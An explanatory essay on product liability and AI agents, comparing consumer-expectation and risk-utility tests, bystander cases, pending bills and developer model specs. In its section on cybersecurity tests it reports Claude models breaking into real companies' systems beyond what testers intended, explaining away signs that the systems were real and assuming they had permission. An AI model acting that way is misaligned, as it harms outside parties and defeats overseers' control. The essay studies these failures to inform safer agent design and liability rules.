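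Negligence is another possible basis for these claims. A woman suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is about a human's crime, and it would be less convincing if the developer's own agent had carried out the harmful act, especially after similar incidents had become public. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an agent will harm outsiders.

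### Bills that choose a test and bills that don't

The AI LEAD Act would adopt something close to the risk-utility test. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it has not become law. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and define a design defect as the Third Restatement does, so an injured person would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risk.

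Other proposals in Congress focus on what agents do to third parties. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties are pressing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, partly to discourage cyberattacks by rogue agents. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If liability depended only on whether an action was unintended and caused harm, neither test would matter much in those cases.

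The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, does not change which test applies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and its bill has no force until a legislature adopts it. The bill mainly seeks to settle who and what product liability covers. It would declare the most capable general-purpose models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, even if the developer supplies the model as an online service. Harmful outputs would count as the product of the model whether or not anybody foresaw them. That would remove the line Conway drew between design and content, although a state law couldn't remove a constitutional objection based on free speech.

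The bill would also bar a developer from arguing in its defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The developer wouldn't be liable for every error, because the injured person would still have to prove a defect. Under section 7, courts would apply the state's existing rules to decide what counts as a defect. They would also have to consider whether people could control the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security protocols, and how well it tested the model before release.

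The section on control is the most useful to users of agents. Its test is whether a person had a genuine capacity to understand, direct and override what the model did, and so could have prevented the harm. The right control mechanism depends on how independently the model works. An interactive model might need approval for each action, while one that works alone would need limits set in advance, continued monitoring and a way to stop it. An agent that pays bills overnight works alone, so a court would look for a list of approved accounts or a spending cap.

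The bill also addresses approval buttons that people click without thinking. Under it, a court can still find a defect if a product's control is impractical to use in realistic conditions. A plaintiff could cite Yan's experiment on approvals to argue that a stream of requests doesn't give users real control. The developer would probably answer that the button was practical and the user was careless.

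Under the other two lists, a court would consider whether safeguards were reasonably robust against hidden instructions, such as those that might be placed in a recipe, and whether the developer had tested the agent's controls in realistic conditions and kept the results. Developers would have to keep logs and test records for six years, and if they couldn't produce them, a court could assume the missing records were unfavourable. That would help a user whose case depends on running the same invoice through the agent again.

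These factors fit some states' tests better than others. In Iowa, which weighs risks against benefits, juries already consider evidence such as a missing control. In Nebraska, juries ask what ordinary consumers expect, but those consumers have never thought about adversarial testing or who can override a model. Jurors there would have to imagine what consumers would expect if they knew about these things, which is roughly Connecticut's approach. The bill therefore keeps the expectations test in name but could push the states that use it towards a risk-utility test.

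Another difficulty is that testing and protocols show how a developer worked, not how safe its agent turned out to be. An agent can lack an inexpensive safeguard despite careful testing, or happen to be safe with little testing. The control factor is tied to the accident because it concerns whether somebody could have prevented the harm. The other two lists have no such condition, so a court would have to avoid treating poor paperwork as proof of a defect.

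The bill might not cover the forged invoice. It applies to models that work across at least two kinds of mental task and that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they operated without meaningful human control. It doesn't cover a small model built only to pay bills, but it could cover the same service running on a leading general-purpose model. Since the bill keeps existing state doctrines, a state that excludes purely financial losses from product liability might well continue to do so.

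### Principles for the judges

The American Law Institute, whose two Restatements gave American courts these tests, is now working on an AI project that its council approved in October 2024. Mark Geistfeld explained then that there weren't yet enough decided cases to restate, so the Institute is writing principles grounded in existing tort law. According to the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project concentrates on bodily injury and property damage, and leaves defamation and privacy to other projects. Cases in which a user loses only money to a forger are also outside its focus.

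The Institute has not published a position on what makes an AI system defective, and only members and participants can access the project's documents. The two reporters who lead the drafting have publicly expressed their own views, which differ. Geistfeld would use the tort warranty described earlier to revive the expectations test for safeguards that malfunction. Ketan Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence, which judges the developer's decisions. A court could use both approaches, applying the expectations test to a fraud filter that fails and negligence to a decision not to build one.

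The people consulted on the project will not all want the same thing. The American Law Institute's list of participants includes Michael Green, Catherine Sharkey, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also includes Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge who examined social media platforms function by function, and David Geiger of the Product Liability Advisory Council, which argued for a single test in *Soule*.

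### Where each test is gaining ground

Consumer expectations have been most useful to plaintiffs where a company, or its software, told people something specific. Jurors can assess the message about a human taking over and the age rating on an app without an expert. The states' deception claims also depend on what people were told. Risk-utility is more prominent when someone has to write a general definition, as in the AI LEAD Act, or when a plaintiff wants a court to order a design change. Legislators can hardly list in a statute what people will expect of agents in five years, though they can list controls and tests.

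Plaintiffs in California have good reason to keep pleading both tests, since Mallory Harcourt's case shows the danger of choosing only one. A judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases may have to decide whether ordinary users have minimum safety expectations of a chatbot. That decision would be the closest yet to a ruling on agents, although it would still concern a chatbot's output rather than an agent's actions.

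## Should an agent do what its user expects when others bear the risk?

When a Tesla killed Naibel Benavides in Florida, she was what lawyers call a bystander, someone harmed by a product she neither bought nor used. The consumer expectations test starts from the expectations of people who chose the product, and so does the common idea that an AI agent should do what its user expects. Courts have had to work out how well those expectations protect everyone else, and engineers who design agents now face the same problem.

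### A drive shaft and a lawn mower

When the American Law Institute published section 402A in 1965, it took no position on whether bystanders could rely on strict liability. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (Peters, 1969), California's Supreme Court decided that they could. Sandra Elmore was driving a Rambler station wagon with fewer than 2,800 miles on it when sparks flew from underneath and it swerved into Anna May Waters's car. An engineer concluded that the drive shaft had dropped onto the road. The court ruled that both women could take their claims against the carmaker and the dealer to a jury.

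In *Elmore*, Justice Peters thought bystanders should, if anything, get more protection than buyers, because a buyer can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker, while a bystander usually can do neither. But the car in that case, a Rambler, had either loose fastenings or weak metal, and a court can call a car with either fault defective without knowing what anybody expected. The court let bystanders sue but did not explain how to judge a design that endangers them.

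Wisconsin courts faced a similar question about a riding mower after an accident in 2004. Michael Horst was mowing in reverse on a John Deere mower and didn't see his two-year-old son behind him. The boy lost both feet. The mower normally stopped its engine and blades when it reversed, but a driver could override this by pressing the brake and a switch, and Horst had done so twice that afternoon. His family argued that the mower should have had no override. They also wanted the jury to consider what an ordinary bystander, rather than an ordinary user, would expect of a mower. The trial judge refused to allow this, and the jury found both parents negligent but not Deere.

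Writing for the majority of Wisconsin's Supreme Court in *Horst v. Deere & Co*, Gableman (2009) upheld the verdict and ruled that bystanders can sue, but that users' expectations determine whether the product was unreasonably dangerous. He doubted that bystanders have expectations about the design of something they don't use and may never have heard of. He asked whether the "ordinary" bystander injured by a combine harvester would be a neighbouring farmer or a city dweller who doesn't know what a combine does. A separate test for bystanders could also make the same mower defective when it hurt a child but not when it hurt the driver. He thought users' expectations would often protect bystanders anyway, because people who buy a mower expect it to be reasonably safe for those around them.

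In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Horst v. Deere & Co* (Crooks, 2009), Justice Crooks mentions another possibility, which the family had raised only in a footnote. Courts could keep the expectations test for users and apply risk-utility when a bystander is hurt. That would meet Gableman's main objection, because courts can compare a combine with a safer one without imagining what a city dweller expects of it. The same product could still pass one test and fail the other, but New York courts already accept that result, as Nancy Denny's case against Ford showed. Gableman went further in a separate opinion in *Horst*, urging the court to adopt the Third Restatement's rule for all design cases.

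Wisconsin's legislature has since required plaintiffs to show a reasonable alternative design, which helps explain why Clune lists Wisconsin as a risk-utility state. But plaintiffs must also prove that the design is "unreasonably dangerous", and Stafford Law's *WI Supreme Court Risk Utility Test Does Not Replace Consumer Contemplation Test* reports a later ruling that users' expectations still decide that question. *Horst* may therefore still matter in Wisconsin.

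### Strangers at a distance

An AI agent can affect anybody with an email address, whereas a mower endangers people within a few yards of it. Much of the agent's usefulness comes from acting on accounts, websites and computer systems that belong to other people. An agent that arranges a holiday, for example, sends messages to hotels, changes entries in an airline's records, and may pass on a travelling companion's passport number.

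Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain why such an agent can harm third parties even when its user means well. It is impractical to foresee every situation and write an instruction for it, so the agent has to fill gaps, possibly in ways that have side effects. They suggest that an injured third party might sue the user for choosing the agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. They also want developers and users to divide liability between themselves by contract. This would give both some certainty, but the hotel and the travelling companion have no part in the negotiations.

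Gableman's strongest objection to a bystander test is weaker here. A stranger may know nothing about how an agent works, or even that an agent sent the message she is reading, but she expects nobody to log in to her account without permission. That expectation is about conduct, and it is the same whether a person or a program logs in. A jury could ask what people may normally do with other people's property and information, which juries already know something about, rather than invent an ordinary bystander's views on software design.

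His reassurance that users expect products to be safe for bystanders is also less convincing for agents. Michael Horst cared more about his son than about mowing the lawn, but the user of a holiday agent has no such tie to a hotel's booking clerk and may not care how the agent gets her a room.

### Why follow the user at all?

An agent that did whatever its developer thought best for everybody would be hard to rely on. A user who tells it to pay the rent needs to know that it will, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Predictability also makes an agent easier to supervise, because a user who knows what the agent should do next will notice when it does something else.

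Consent is another reason for an agent to do what its user expects. A user who knows what her agent will do and asks for it anyway has accepted the risk to herself. She may also want something that a cost-benefit calculation would reject, such as sending a furious resignation letter tonight. The agent can point out that she hasn't found another job, but whether to resign is her decision.

Many AI researchers mean a similar goal by "alignment". In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers now call this intent alignment. Christiano compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries hard but can still misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect.

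An agent can therefore be intent-aligned without meeting its user's expectations. An agent that pays a forged invoice while trying to pay the real supplier is aligned in Christiano's sense, even though its user expected the money to reach the supplier. An agent that helps the forger write the invoice is aligned with the forger. The definition was not meant to cover everything that makes an AI safe, and it leaves out competence and the interests of anyone but the operator.

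### Working out what the user expects

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, observe that people often ask for the wrong thing because they misunderstand the situation. In their example, a supervisor wants a machine to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but she has mixed up the switches. Any instruction that makes sense to her will therefore send the machine to the unsafe state. They conclude that the agent should aim for the outcome the user expects, even where that means departing from her instruction.

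In their mathematics, the instruction is a reward function, a score that the agent tries to maximise. A plan is a rule for what to do in each state of the world, and x(s) measures how often the plan leads to state s, giving less weight to later visits. An expectation limits x for some set of states. The simplest expectations are that the agent never enters a forbidden state and that it does reach a goal:

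x(forbidden) = 0 and x(goal) > 0

An instruction is misspecified if it seems adequate given what the user believes, but at least one of the plans that score highest in reality breaks one of her expectations. The agent can't see these expectations, so it infers them from her instruction and her beliefs. The table applies this method to a user who wants 50 gigabytes of free space on her computer with as few deletions as possible.

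| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Start with the user's instruction and her beliefs about the task | She thinks her downloads folder holds 60 gigabytes |
| List what every best plan would do if she were right, as possible goals | Free the space, empty the downloads folder |
| List what no best plan would do if she were right, as possibly forbidden | Delete her photographs, delete her saved films |
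| Look for a plan that works in reality, reaches every possible goal and does nothing on the second list | There isn't one, because the folder holds only five gigabytes |
| Ask about something that stands in the way | "Do I need to avoid deleting the films?" |
| Correct the lists and look again | She says no, so the agent deletes the films and keeps the photographs |

The agent repeats the last three steps until it finds a plan or establishes that none exists. An agent that only maximised its score might have deleted the photographs, since she hadn't thought it would need to touch them and so never told it not to.

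Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of simulated grid, in which a robot had to reach a goal and avoid certain squares. The method needed an average of 1.4 to 14 questions per task, depending on the grid. An established method that infers the user's true goals without questions broke roughly one to six expectations per task. The new method is guaranteed to break none, but only because the researchers gave it an exact description of the user's beliefs and a computer answered every question correctly. Real users' beliefs about AI are hard to describe and often mistaken.

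Even a perfect version of the method would protect other people only as far as the user cared about them. Suppose the agent could free up space by deleting a colleague's files from a shared drive. Under the method, it would list the deletion as possibly forbidden and ask the user. If she said it didn't matter, the agent would delete the files, even though it should have asked the colleague.

### A table for six

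An agent's action can be expected or unexpected by its user and safe or unsafe for others, which gives four combinations. Suppose the user asks the agent to find a table for six on Saturday night.

| | Reasonably safe for others | Not reasonably safe for others |
|---|---|---|
| The user expects it | The agent books a free table on a restaurant's website | It reserves tables at ten restaurants and cancels nine an hour before dinner |
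| The user doesn't expect it | It could take over another party's booking because of a fault in the website, but leaves the booking alone and reports that it found no table | It takes over the other party's booking |

The two standards agree about the first booking and the stolen one but disagree about the ten reservations. The user may have done this by phone for years and be delighted that the agent does it faster, so an agent designed only to satisfy her has no reason to stop. If half of the nine cancelled tables stay empty and each would have brought in $200, the restaurants lose $900 so that she can put off choosing where to eat.

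The two standards also lead to different judgments of the agent that comes back without a table. It has disappointed a user who expected it to find one, which counts against it under a strict reading of the expectations standard. A developer that trained its agent only on users' ratings might teach it to exploit the fault, particularly if users never learned where the table came from.

This doesn't mean that the agent should weigh everyone's interests before each action. Taking the last free table in a restaurant disappoints somebody, but no one would call it unsafe. People may compete for free tables but not take ones that others have booked, and a simple sum of gains and losses doesn't capture that distinction. The sum might even favour taking a booked table if the user's party were celebrating a ninetieth birthday and the other party were having an ordinary meal.

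Rane's work on the reasonable person suggests a way to include such rules without abandoning the user. Rane describes a 1917 New York case in which a fashion designer argued that her agent had never promised to make any effort to sell her designs. Judge Cardozo held that the promise was implied, since the contract made no sense without it. Rane would like AI systems to understand language this way, including its unspoken assumptions. By the same reasoning, "find me a table" implies "without taking somebody else's". Most users would agree if asked, so respecting the limit usually serves both the user and the other person.

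The difficult case is a user who wouldn't agree. Her agent then has to disappoint her, but it remains fairly predictable if it declines and explains why. If it secretly books a worse restaurant, or reports her to the ten restaurants, it replaces her judgment with its own in a way she couldn't have planned for. Limiting what the agent will do for her leaves her with more control than giving it a general duty to act for everyone's good.

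### What the developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) told models to obey users and developers except when an instruction fell into specific categories, such as requests for help with a violent act. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents must often fill in details their instructions leave out, and should carefully control real-world side effects when they do.

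OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling the first, faithfulness to human intent, "the foundation of this approach". Users direct the model's work within limits set by OpenAI and each application's developer. Under a new section, models should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, which is broadly the aim of Mechergui and Sreedharan's mathematical method.

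Two of the other values limit what an agent may do in order to protect other people. Minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences, which resemble the foreseeable risks in the Third Restatement. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. It could explain why an agent may take a free table but not a booked one.

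It is less clear how a model should choose when these values conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. The ten reservations are a hard case because they are legal, common and rude. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

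The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 distinguishes those whose instructions Claude acts on (Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users) from everyone else Claude deals with. When Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Under the constitution, users may take many risks with their own lives, and one factor in judging a harm is whether it falls only on people who have consented to it. Claude should also consider what a conscientious professional would do, and such a professional doesn't harm third parties on a client's behalf.

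Neither document gives a stranger any legal rights, though her lawyer could quote either as evidence. Lucille McCabe used Honda's manual that way although she hadn't relied on it, and the Raines are using OpenAI's earlier guidelines against the company. A court that followed *Horst* would still ask what such statements led users to expect, and probably few users have thought about what the documents promise other people.

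### When tests reached real companies

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told to retrieve a piece of information from a fictional company and was also told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because somebody had set up the test environment incorrectly. Anthropic first reported three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An assessment in September added a fourth and revised the explanation.

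The people running the tests expected the models to attack something, but certainly not a real company. The break-ins were both unexpected and unsafe, so they fail both standards, but each standard suggests a different account of what went wrong.

The testers had asked for an attack and told the models that they could not reach any real systems, and none of the instructions defined which systems were fair targets. From the testers' point of view, the fault can therefore look like a misunderstanding. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that they were on the real internet.

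One experiment that separates these accounts well replayed, with changes, an incident in which a model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model continued to interact with the company's systems about two-thirds of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23 per cent, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. The model's behaviour depended much more on whether it seemed to have permission than on whether it might hurt somebody.

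That combination is dangerous in an agent that is otherwise trying to follow its instructions. If the agent overestimates what its user has authorised, making it more faithful to the user won't protect a stranger, because it already treats its actions as authorised. The company that owned the system had authorised nothing, and the testers' expectations were irrelevant to the company.

Judging an agent by reasonable safety includes looking at the precautions that people could have taken. The testers could have checked that the environment was isolated, which Anthropic believes would have prevented all the incidents. They could also have listed the permitted targets, but this would have been less reliable, because the effect of an instruction can weaken as a model works, while a barrier outside the model doesn't weaken in this way. When researchers reminded another model of the limits of its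 task, it stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since.

Anthropic argues that Claude should behave appropriately even when isolation and other protections fail. In simulated versions of the worst incident, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the model responsible. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But it didn't find the problem in its tests before release, so that judgment deserves some caution.

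### Who should say yes?

Asking for confirmation seems to combine the two standards. The agent stops before a risky step, describes it and learns what the user expects. If she alone bears the risk and understands the question, her answer nearly settles whether the agent should proceed.

John Deere's mower already worked roughly like this. It stopped when it went into reverse, and the driver had to press a switch to continue. Michael Horst had read the manual's warnings about children and pressed the switch anyway. His confirmation made it easier to blame him, but it did not make his son, who was the one in danger, any safer. The design his family preferred would have removed the choice, which would have inconvenienced owners who needed to reverse with an attachment running.

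The same choice between asking the user and forbidding the action arises with agents. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to change a booking it didn't make. In ten of them, the change would cost a stranger $90. In the other 90, it would save the user $2 worth of effort and harm no one, perhaps because her husband made the booking. Answering each question takes 50 cents' worth of her attention. She approves every harmless change and two-thirds of the harmful ones, which is roughly the rate at which the rule-writers in Yan's experiment approved actions beyond the task.

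Compared with letting the agent act without asking, having it ask the user first prevents a third of the $900 in harm and costs $50, a gain of $250. Forbidding the changes prevents all the harm but loses $180 of convenience, a gain of $720. If each harmless change were worth $10, forbidding them would gain nothing and asking would be better. Asking therefore suits actions that are usually harmless and valuable, while forbidding suits those that seldom help the user much but can badly hurt someone else.

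The demands on a user's attention also grow quickly. An agent that did 20 tasks a day and asked four questions about each, which is within the range in Mechergui and Sreedharan's simulations, would interrupt its user 80 times a day. Gabison and Xian call human oversight costly but say it remains the gold standard in principles for governing AI. If a user answers 80 questions a day, the agent can probably learn little from her approvals about what she wants and even less about what is safe.

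When an agent asks its user to confirm an action, it would do better to at least mention the other person who bears the risk. A user is likely to say yes to "Change the booking?" but might stop to think if asked, "This will cancel another customer's table. Continue?" In Anthropic's replays, the model that had attacked a real company initially said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised. When researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model said every time that it had no permission. An agent could ask itself the same questions before it acts, though researchers would have to test whether the answers change what it does.

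Sometimes the agent can ask the person whose permission it needs, for example by emailing the restaurant, or it could follow rules that a website publishes for automated visitors. This protects strangers better than asking the user, but it also takes up the strangers' attention. A restaurant with 30 tables can't answer questions from 3,000 agents every Saturday, and it might reasonably prefer that they leave other people's bookings alone instead of asking.
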